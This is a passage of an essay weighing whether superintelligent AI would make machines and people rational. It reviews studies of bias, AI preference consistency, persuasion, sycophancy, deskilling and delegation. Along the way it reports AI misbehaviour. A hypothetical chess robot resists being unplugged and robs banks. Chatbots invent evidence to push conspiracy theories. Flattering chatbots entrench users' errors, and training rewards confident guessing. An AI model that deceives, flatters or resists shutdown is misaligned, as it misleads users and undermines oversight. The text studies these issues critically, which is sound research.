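Consistency also takes engineering time and computing power. Engineers who spend a month removing a machine's circular preferences could have spent it teaching the machine about finance, which might protect it from far larger losses. Calculating expected utility exactly can take an impossible amount of computing power, for reasons like those that make exact probabilistic reasoning so slow.

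Bales describes another drawback, which arises when a machine with circular preferences designs its successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor consistent, it must drop or reverse one of these preferences. If it makes the successor prefer A to C, the successor may pay to exchange C for A, which the first machine considers a change for the worse. So the first machine has a reason to leave the inconsistency in place.

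Bales ends with the weaker claim that pressure of this kind should push AI towards consistency, especially in situations that it meets often or in which others are likely to exploit it. That seems right, but it is not enough to support the cure argument. A machine might become very rational about routine trades and much less so about one-off decisions, such as how to treat digital beings, where nobody has had the chance to find and correct its errors.

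### Clever people and their biases

Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that many animals come close to meeting the conditions for maximizing expected utility, while humans, though more intelligent, break them in various ways. One likely reason is that people notice and care about more things. A bee choosing between two flowers probably considers little besides nectar and distance, so it has few opportunities to choose inconsistently. A woman choosing between two jobs may consider her salary, her sister, the weather and what her father would have thought, which gives her many more.

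This might also apply to machines. A superintelligence that could represent the world in much finer detail than we can would have far more preferences to keep consistent.

In 2008, Stanovich and his colleague Richard West reported seven studies of whether university students with greater cognitive ability were less prone to biases. They measured ability by scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. They generally gave different versions of a problem to different groups, so that no student could see what the researchers were comparing. Many of the best-known biases were unrelated to ability. These included base-rate neglect, anchoring, the conjunction fallacy and the sunk-cost effect, which is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it.

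The more able students did do better on some other problems. In one type, people predict a series of random events, such as tosses of the bent coin mentioned earlier, which lands heads 70% of the time. Many people call heads on about 70% of tosses instead of every time, which lowers their success rate from 70% to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Students with higher scores were less likely to make this mistake. They were also better at judging whether an argument was valid when they disbelieved its conclusion.

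Stanovich and West explained the difference by arguing that to avoid an error, a person has to know the relevant rule, notice that it applies, and hold back the tempting answer long enough to work out the correct one. Intelligence helps mostly with the last of these. If nothing in the problem suggests that the tempting answer is wrong, an intelligent student is as likely as anyone else to give it.

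These results probably understate how much intelligence helps. The students had all done well enough to get into university, and a link with intelligence is harder to detect among people whose intelligence is fairly similar. Stanovich and his colleagues later built a much longer test of rational thinking. Its total score is fairly strongly related to intelligence, so on the whole more intelligent people do reason better.

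The long test does not measure myside bias, the habit of judging evidence more kindly when it favours one's own side. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban the car. Stanovich and West told other students the same thing about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only about 51% thought Germany should ban it. More intelligent students were just as biased as the rest, and a 2013 review by Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak found very little relation between intelligence and myside bias across many experiments of different kinds.

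Intelligence does not help people see their own biases either. In 2012, West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich described several classic biases to students, 482 of them in the first study, and asked how prone to each bias they and other people were. Most students thought others were more biased than they were. This "bias blind spot" was no smaller among the more able students and, if anything, was slightly larger. The more able students might have been right about themselves, but students without a blind spot did no better at avoiding the biases, so thinking oneself less biased than others was little guide to how well one reasoned.

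This result shows that someone can be able to find faults in reasoning without being able to find their own. That is a problem for Omohundro's argument, which relies on the machine to detect its own faults. The result is not decisive, because people can't read the workings of their own brains and have to judge themselves by introspection, while a machine might have much better evidence about itself.

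#### Whether intelligence makes partisans worse

A well-known experiment suggested that intelligence could even increase bias. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results from an invented study. In one version, the study was a trial of a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

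The cream seems to do harm, because 75% of the patients who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't use it. Many people see that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works. Most participants got the answer wrong, though those who were good with numbers did better.

Other participants saw the same figures in a table about whether cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns had more or less crime. Their politics affected their answers, especially if they were good with numbers. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it did not, compared with 25 points for the less numerate. Kahan argued that people accepted the obvious reading of the table when they liked it, and that those with the skill to look more closely and find the error did so only when they didn't.

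The accountant uses her intelligence in the same way when she examines only the bad quarterly results. But the experiment has not replicated well. In 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues repeated it on a large scale with an analysis plan fixed in advance. They found that people still favoured answers that suited their politics, but found no good evidence that numerate people did so more. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans.

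The evidence therefore shows that greater intelligence does not make people much less partisan, though it does not show that it makes them more so. This still weakens premise 4, because if people's reasoning improved in step with their intelligence, numerate participants should have been the fairest judges of the handgun data.

A defender of premise 4 can argue that myside bias in humans may exist because our ancestors needed to stay loyal to their group and think well of themselves, and that machines have no such history. This argument is reasonable for a mind designed from scratch, but today's AI systems learn largely from text that people wrote and may pick up human habits of reasoning along with human knowledge.

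### Bias in AI systems

Early tests suggested that language models had picked up human reasoning errors and then lost them. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave models trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Larger models gave more of the wrong answers that people give, until ChatGPT, which mostly avoided them. Solving such puzzles today is weak evidence of rationality, because the puzzles and their solutions are widely available online.

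Later researchers found biases in less familiar problems. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several chatbots with people on moral dilemmas. The chatbots were more biased than people towards doing nothing. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so their advice could depend on whether they were asked, for example, about keeping a law or repealing it. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which suggests that making a system more useful can make it less rational.

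Training can also reward overconfidence. Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that language models invent facts partly because of how developers score them. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly would score an average of 0.2 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Over thousands of questions, the test favours models that guess. Deducting points for wrong answers would help, which fits Bales's conclusion that pressure removes only the errors that put a system at a disadvantage.

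All the chatbots in the 2025 comparison are now several generations old, and current systems may well have fewer of these particular faults. Premise 4 depends more on whether the faults shrink as models become more capable, and two larger pieces of research seem to support opposite answers.

#### More consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and made them choose one from each pair. They measured each model's capability by its score on a broad multiple-choice exam.

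More capable models were more consistent on nearly every test. The researchers checked sets of three outcomes for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would make a quarter of these sets circular, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

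The models' preferences partly predicted what they chose in other settings. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

This is the best evidence so far for something like Omohundro's prediction, but it has limits. To control for the order of the options, the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picked the first option would therefore count as indifferent, though one could equally call it inconsistent. The models' consistency also emerged during ordinary training, rather than through the self-examination and rewriting that Omohundro imagined.

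One of the findings also points the other way. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of between one month and five years. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which also describes how people tend to value future rewards, and across models the fit improved with size. They emphasize that such a curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. But it is also a classic source of inconsistency, as a simple version shows:

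value today = amount ÷ (1 + 0.1 × months of delay)

An agent with this rule would take $1,000 now over $1,200 in three months, because the later sum is worth only 1,200 ÷ 1.3 = $923 to it. If both payments come a year later, the $1,000 is worth 1,000 ÷ 2.2 = $455 and the $1,200 is worth 1,200 ÷ 2.5 = $480, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When the year is up, it changes its mind and takes the smaller one. People do the same when they resolve to go to bed early and then watch another episode. If the models really value money this way, the larger ones have fewer circular preferences but have developed the human tendency to abandon plans when an immediate reward is available.

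#### Less consistent failures

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues looked at how models fail. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that is the same every time, like bathroom scales that always read two kilos light. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

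incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than small models, and sometimes less. The researchers concluded that making models larger would probably not be enough to eliminate incoherence. One of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had suggested in 2023 that more intelligent agents generally behave less coherently.

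However, a model can become more incoherent by this measure while making fewer mistakes. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, so its total error is 10 and its incoherence is 20%. A larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1. Its incoherence is 50%, but its total error is 2, so most people would trust it more than the small model.

Random errors are also easier to correct than systematic ones. If a model gets a sum wrong in a different way each time, its owner can ask it a hundred times and take the most common answer. This doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake on every attempt. It also works only when the owner can compare the answers before acting. An AI managing a power station, for example, can't run the same day a hundred times and keep the best result.

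The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for a single choice between two short descriptions, while Hägele and colleagues included tasks with many steps. Together, the studies suggest that more capable models have clearer preferences but may not act on them reliably when a task is long or difficult.

Neither tested for the form of myside bias that matters most here, in which a model that has committed itself to a conclusion judges new evidence unfairly. For an AI that does research, judging new evidence fairly would be at least as important as having consistent views. The evidence from humans is a reason not to assume that this ability will improve along with a model's other abilities.

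### Rational about what?

Even if engineers overcame all these difficulties and built a perfectly rational machine, its goals might not include helping anyone. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he set out in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, you can't infer a mind's goals from its intelligence, just as you can't infer a ship's longitude from its latitude.

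The thesis is plausible because knowing the facts does not determine what to do about them. Two perfect chess players, one who wants to win and one who wants to lose as quickly as possible, would agree about what every move leads to but choose different moves, and neither could point to an error in the other's choice.

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It can't play if it's unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to rob banks. Omohundro compared the robot to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". None of this behaviour comes from a bias, and a more rational version of the robot would be better at it. He thought designers would have to give such systems cooperative goals, and that society would need laws to restrain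 them.

When he was young, Yudkowsky rejected this view, arguing that sufficiently smart minds would discover objective values and act on them. Even if such values exist, a machine might understand them and not care, just as a person can understand the rules of cricket without wanting to play.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) object on different grounds. They argue that a very capable AI might change its own goals to bargain, promise and threaten more effectively. For example, a machine could adopt the goal of retaliating against anyone who harmed it, whatever the cost, and then let other machines inspect its code, which would give them good reason to leave it alone. Omohundro had accepted a case like this as an exception to his rule that machines would protect their original goals. If such changes are common, a machine's goals depend partly on its intelligence, and machines in fierce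 competition might end up with nearly the same goals.

This is a good objection to treating intelligence and goals as unrelated in practice, but it does not affect the claim about which combinations of the two are possible. It also gives people little reassurance, because the goals that spread would be those that worked best on other powerful agents, and people would benefit only as far as they had something to bargain with.

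Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable language models had more similar preferences. One might expect this if intelligence led minds towards the correct values, but they suspect the simpler explanation that the models learned from much of the same text. Developers can also change a model's values afterwards. When the researchers trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political biases shrank, including on questions that were not in the training.

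The models' shared values were not reassuring either. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, it might deny preferring one country's people to another's. The researchers could calculate these exchange rates only because GPT-4o's preferences were fairly consistent.

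## Machines that advise and teach us

Premise 5 of the cure argument is that the machine's rationality would reach people. In the mildest version, people still make their own decisions but reason better because a machine advises or teaches them. Nobody can test this with a superintelligence yet, but researchers have studied people who learn from today's AI or ask it for advice. Some came to reason better, while others became more confident in their mistakes.

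A machine might improve people's judgement only while they consult it, or the improvement might last after they stop. A satnav, for example, helps a driver find an address in a strange city, but if her phone dies on the way home, she may have no idea where she is. Temporary improvement would be enough for the middle version of the claim about superintelligence, in which people decide better with help. The strong version, in which people stop being irrational, requires lasting improvement.

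### Learning from machines

The longest record of people learning from a superhuman machine comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and professionals were soon able to study with programs that played better than any human. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used another superhuman program, KataGo, to grade each move:

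quality = 100% − (chance of winning after the program's best move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If the program's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97%.

Go players hardly improved in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, and then they improved sharply. They also began to leave familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the superhuman programs appeared, the move that first left a familiar sequence was on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.1 points, and the other moves had improved as well.

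Shin and colleagues found that memorizing the programs' moves could not fully explain the players' improvement. About 60% of the human moves differed from the one KataGo would have chosen, and those moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point almost every game had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

Professionals can't consult a program during a match, so the players seem to have improved their own judgement, as the strong version requires. But the study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so it can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, though the timing makes other explanations unlikely. The players also kept training with the programs, and nobody knows how long the improvement would last if they stopped. Better judgement in Go also may not carry over to other decisions, such as choosing a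 pension.

A few researchers have tried to teach decision-making more directly. In 2022, Frederick Callaway and colleagues, including Lieder and Griffiths, tested a computer tutor for planning. People chose a route through a network of payoffs, and could pay a small fee to look at a payoff in advance. The largest gains and losses came at the ends of the routes, so it was best to look there first. The tutor made people wait whenever they looked in the wrong place. People who practised with it planned better than people who trained in more conventional ways, and the benefit lasted and carried over to a harder task. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that people who could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4 made forecasts about a quarter more accurate than those of a comparison group. The researchers measured accuracy only while the chatbot was available.

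### Arguing people out of false beliefs

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because people who believe them often have a ready answer to any objection. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot running GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds, while a control group chatted about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell, though the chatbot had not discussed them. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

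*Science*, which published the paper, has since issued an expression of concern, after the researchers reported errors in their data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that they had screened participants inconsistently and that a fault in their code had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, in which the main analyses cover 2,044 believers instead of the original 2,190. The average fall in belief is still about 20% and still lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments, so it is probably sound. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a later study by Rabb,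 Levontin and colleagues, including all three of the original researchers, found a similar effect on antisemitic beliefs.

Someone who was 80% confident that the moon landings were faked would still be 64% confident after a 20% fall, so the effect is well short of a cure. But the result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to help the accountant sell her losing shares, because a chatbot could answer every excuse she came up with, whereas her friends eventually run out of facts or patience.

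### Arguing people into them

The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told a chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. With a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the ordinary version, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant in either experiment.

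One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, that estimate rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which the chatbot corrected its false claims, lowered it to 10%.

The truth did have some advantages. The chatbot was more likely to cause large shifts in belief when it argued against a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Corrections generally left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. People were also much more willing to write social media posts against a theory after hearing the case against it than in favour of one after hearing the case for it.

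The chatbot's instructions also made a large difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in the theories by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. In some conversations it began to list the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote.

But the chatbot could still do harm when its claims were accurate, because true statements can mislead people. A chatbot could correctly say that governments have carried out secret experiments on their own citizens and that aircraft leave long white trails, without mentioning that the trails are made of ice. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the conspiracy theory by about 11 points.

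### Why persuasion does not depend on truth

Arguments for false beliefs can work so well because facts are hard to check during a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study of persuasion, with almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, a person in Britain rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the proposals, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

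| Who did the persuading | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | About 13 |

AI also raised over three times as much extra money for charity as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm.

Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It answered almost instantly, with nearly 300 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across groups, the number of factual claims per conversation predicted persuasiveness better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the people being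 persuaded thought the other side had made things up.

If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, a more persuasive adviser helps only to the extent that it is right. Suppose 1,000 people ask an adviser about questions on which they are undecided, and it argues for the truth in 700 cases and for an error in 300. If it convinces one person in ten, 70 people gain a true belief and 30 gain a false one. If it becomes three times as persuasive, 210 people gain a true belief and 90 gain a false one. An adviser that was wrong more often than right would do more harm as it became more persuasive.

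Most of the change in opinion also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading limits both the harm from a single misleading conversation and the benefit from a single honest one. An adviser might have to keep talking to people to keep their beliefs accurate.

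### Advisers that agree too readily

A chatbot can also make people's judgement worse by agreeing with them. Researchers call this sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. One set of questions came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. When the forum's readers had decided the writer was wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

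The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. In another experiment, the advice had the same effect whether people were told it came from an AI or a person.

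It is hard to know how much of this gap flattery caused, because criticism may have lowered the other group's confidence. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) separates these effects by including a neutral chatbot that presents several points of view without taking sides. But Cheng and colleagues, in a 2025 version of their paper, also found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's perspective, so its users had less information for judging their own behaviour.

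In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically that an adviser like this could mislead even a perfectly rational Bayesian if she did not know how it chose its evidence. They use a well-known puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and guess the rule behind them. In their version, all three numbers must be even, but many people guess that the numbers go up by two.

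To see what goes wrong, suppose 1,000 sequences fit the rule "even numbers" and only 10 of these also fit the rule "go up by two". A user who considers the two rules equally likely asks a chatbot for another example and sees 8-10-12.

- If the chatbot picks at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 is 1 in 10 if the rule is "going up by two" and 1 in 1,000 if it is "even numbers". The user should therefore change her odds from 1 to 1 to 100 to 1 in favour of "going up by two".
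- If the chatbot picks a sequence *because* it fits her guess, she is equally likely to see 8-10-12 whichever rule is true. It tells her nothing, and her odds should stay at 1 to 1.

A user who wrongly thinks a chatbot chose its examples at random will become almost certain of a rule that may be false. If the true rule is "even numbers", a random example would disprove her guess 99% of the time, but an agreeable chatbot will never give her an example that disproves it. The chatbot needn't say anything false, since 8-10-12 does fit the true rule.

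Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who made a guess in each of three rounds and received a new sequence from GPT-5.1 between them. When the sequences were random, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with only 5.9% when the chatbot behaved as it ordinarily does. Confidence fell by 57 points out of 100 with random sequences and rose by 5 with the ordinary chatbot. Most people in both groups failed to find the rule, but those who saw random sequences had at least learned to doubt their guess. The puzzle takes about five minutes and the result has no consequences for participants, so people might be more careful with questions that matter to them, or less careful because they already have strong opinions.

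An agreeable chatbot would easily mislead the accountant. If she tells it that her company's good quarterly results point to a recovery, it may find her three other encouraging figures, all correct.

### Skills that fade

Even good advice can leave people worse off once it stops, if they have let the machine do work they used to do themselves. Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and many trials have found that they detect more of them with AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it after they had been using it routinely,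 according to HMP Global Learning Network.

That is a large fall, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points. The researchers compared different patients at different times instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have contributed. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, suggested to Fortune (2025) that the doctors had come to rely on the AI too much, but he described this as speculation. However, in a later study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors seemed to learn from the AI.

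An experiment in schools gives clearer evidence, because the researchers decided who would use AI. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in an exam that they took without the chatbot. Students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher than those without AI during practice and about the same in the exam.

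The ordinary chatbot probably did harm because students used it to get answers instead of thinking through the problems themselves. The hints avoided this harm, and students who received them did much better while they had the machine. Without it, they did no better at mathematics than students who had worked from books.

Losing a skill matters more when the machine that replaces it can fail. Few people regret that they can't calculate square roots by hand, because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong. But a doctor who can no longer spot adenomas well on her own is also less able to notice when the AI has missed one.

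### Why some people learned and others did not

Go players could judge an idea by how it worked in their games, but most people asking for advice have no such test. A professional who copies a machine's move without understanding it will soon meet an opponent who exploits that. People in the planning experiment also saw how much they had won or lost. A man who asks a chatbot whether he was right to shout at his sister gets no score, and if she stops calling, he may blame her instead of concluding that he was wrong.

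The results also depend on the machine's objective. GPT-4o argued people out of conspiracy theories or into them, depending on its instructions, with the same knowledge and skill. KataGo is designed to win at Go, so a player's feelings don't affect its moves. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and since people tend to prefer agreement, the training rewards it. Cheng and colleagues note that companies have little reason to change this while flattery keeps users coming back.

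The other important difference is how the two groups practised. Go players studied the machines' moves and then had to find their own in matches. Most of the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot could finish their practice without working anything out. Both versions of the chatbot used the same underlying model, so the students would not necessarily have learned more from a more capable machine.

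Some of an AI's advantages, such as writing 300 words in a second, may be impossible to teach people. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the elite debaters two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could argue with it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's opinion, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

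Some human errors come from not knowing the right method, and others come from too little computing power. A machine can teach someone to interpret a positive breast-screening result, but not to follow a million lines of play in chess. A good teacher might therefore cure the first kind of error, but people could avoid the second kind only by continuing to ask the machine.

### What a superintelligent adviser would change

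Many of the faults these experiments found are specific to particular products, and developers may be able to remove them. Costello, Pelrine and their colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories. Three did, and raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. If developers can build one model that resists such instructions, they can presumably build others. A superintelligence might also be a far better teacher than any present system, because it could work out which explanation a particular person would understand and when to let her struggle.

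But greater intelligence would make some of the problems worse. People can check advice most easily when they know nearly as much as the adviser. A patient can't easily check a doctor's advice, and if a mind were as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, we could check its advice only by waiting to see how it turned out. For decisions such as how to treat digital beings, that might take decades, and people might never agree on whether the advice had been good.

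Machines would probably become more persuasive too. The three models that followed their instructions moved people further than GPT-4o had, both towards conspiracy theories and away from them, although the comparison is between separate groups of participants. If a superintelligence were much more persuasive, its users might end up believing whatever it chose. These beliefs might be true, and people might act on them sensibly, but holding them would show that the machine was honest and well informed, and would be little evidence of how well its users reasoned.

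The experiments were also short. Most of the conversations lasted minutes, and few researchers followed people for more than a few months. Someone who talked every day from childhood to a wise and honest machine might absorb its habits of thought, as children do from their parents. She might equally never develop her own, since a better answer would always be available. The Go players are the closest thing to long-term evidence, but they had chosen a career in which they could not consult the machine during a match.

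People would also have to want a good adviser. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more than the honest one. The accountant might well pay for a machine that praised her patience rather than one that told her to sell.

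## Machines that decide for us, alter us, or act on what we would want

A superintelligent adviser can't help the accountant if she ignores it or pays for flattery instead. But a machine could manage her money itself, alter how her brain works, or work out what she would want if she reasoned better and act on that. None of these requires her to listen, so premise 5 of the cure argument might hold even if advice failed. It is less clear that any of them would make her more rational.

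### Handing over the decision

People already leave some decisions to statistical rules, often with good reason. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between experts and simple formulas, and found that the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of this kind, on subjects such as medical diagnosis and reoffending. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%.

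American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program to make this prediction from the records of hundreds of thousands of cases in New York City.

Comparing the program with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers used differences in leniency between judges who see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The program picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to send to jail. The lenient judge released all 90, so the researchers know how each of them behaved and can compare the 80 the program would have released with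 the 80 the strict judge released.

In one simulation, the program reduced crime, measured mainly by failures to return to court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The judges had released about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, later noted that the same judge also treats similar cases differently from day to day. A second program that had learned only to imitate the judges outperformed them too, presumably because it applied their usual standards every time.

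A simulation doesn't test a program in a working court, where judges may care about things the program did not predict, such as whether a defendant would lose his job if jailed. Judges may also notice something important that is missing from the records. But when economists studied judges who could overrule a program's recommendations, about 90% did worse than the program when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, so it can be worth leaving a person in charge if we can find someone who improves on the program.

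### Whether bypassing an error cures it

A judge who follows the program makes better decisions, but his own judgement may be no better than before. One can argue that this doesn't matter, because people want good judgement mostly for what it gets them. A defendant who avoids months of needless jail has no reason to care whether the judge has improved. Handing over a decision can also be rational in itself. A woman who knows that she spends whatever is in her bank account might ask her employer to pay part of her wages straight into a pension. She still has a weakness for spending, but she has recognized it and limited the damage, whereas the accountant sees no need for such an arrangement.

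The argument from autonomy is that people have an interest in making their own choices, even bad ones. Part of this interest is practical, since people learn from their mistakes and often know things about their own lives that a machine does not. But some choices matter because of who makes them. Suppose a machine could choose husbands, and the women who used it were happier on average than those who chose for themselves. A woman could still refuse to use it without being irrational, because she may want a marriage she has chosen herself.

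Autonomy is a weak objection to using the program in bail decisions, since nobody has a right to make mistakes with another person's liberty. It is a stronger objection to a machine that took over the accountant's savings against her will, though most people would accept some interference if she would otherwise lose her home.

People could also hand over control gradually. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse discuss the possibility that people will voluntarily pass more and more of government, business and culture to machines that do the work better. Each step might be sensible, yet people could end up with little influence over their own societies.

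Someone must also tell the machine what to aim for. The bail program can estimate that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing his court date, but it can't determine how high that chance must be to justify jailing him. A city that let a machine decide would still have to tell it how to weigh a missed hearing against a month in jail, or trust it to find out what the city's people want.

### Changing the brain

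Delegation supports only the middle version of the claim about superintelligence, because the strong version requires people themselves to change. Kurzweil hoped that merging with machines would change them. As of 2026, technologies that might one day do this exist only in early forms.

Brain–computer links read signals from nerve cells, and some can send signals back. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that an implant let a man with severe paralysis speak through a computer with about 97% of his words correct. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, put its first implant in a person the same year. These devices restore lost abilities, but nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person reason better.

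*Biological enhancement* includes drugs and genetic selection. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave healthy volunteers stimulants often taken as "smart drugs", then asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag. On the drugs, the volunteers tried harder but worked less effectively. Selecting embryos by their genes may do a little more for intelligence. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing a couple's most promising embryo would add only about 2.5 IQ points on average. The research on clever people's biases suggests that extra IQ might do nothing to reduce many kinds of error.

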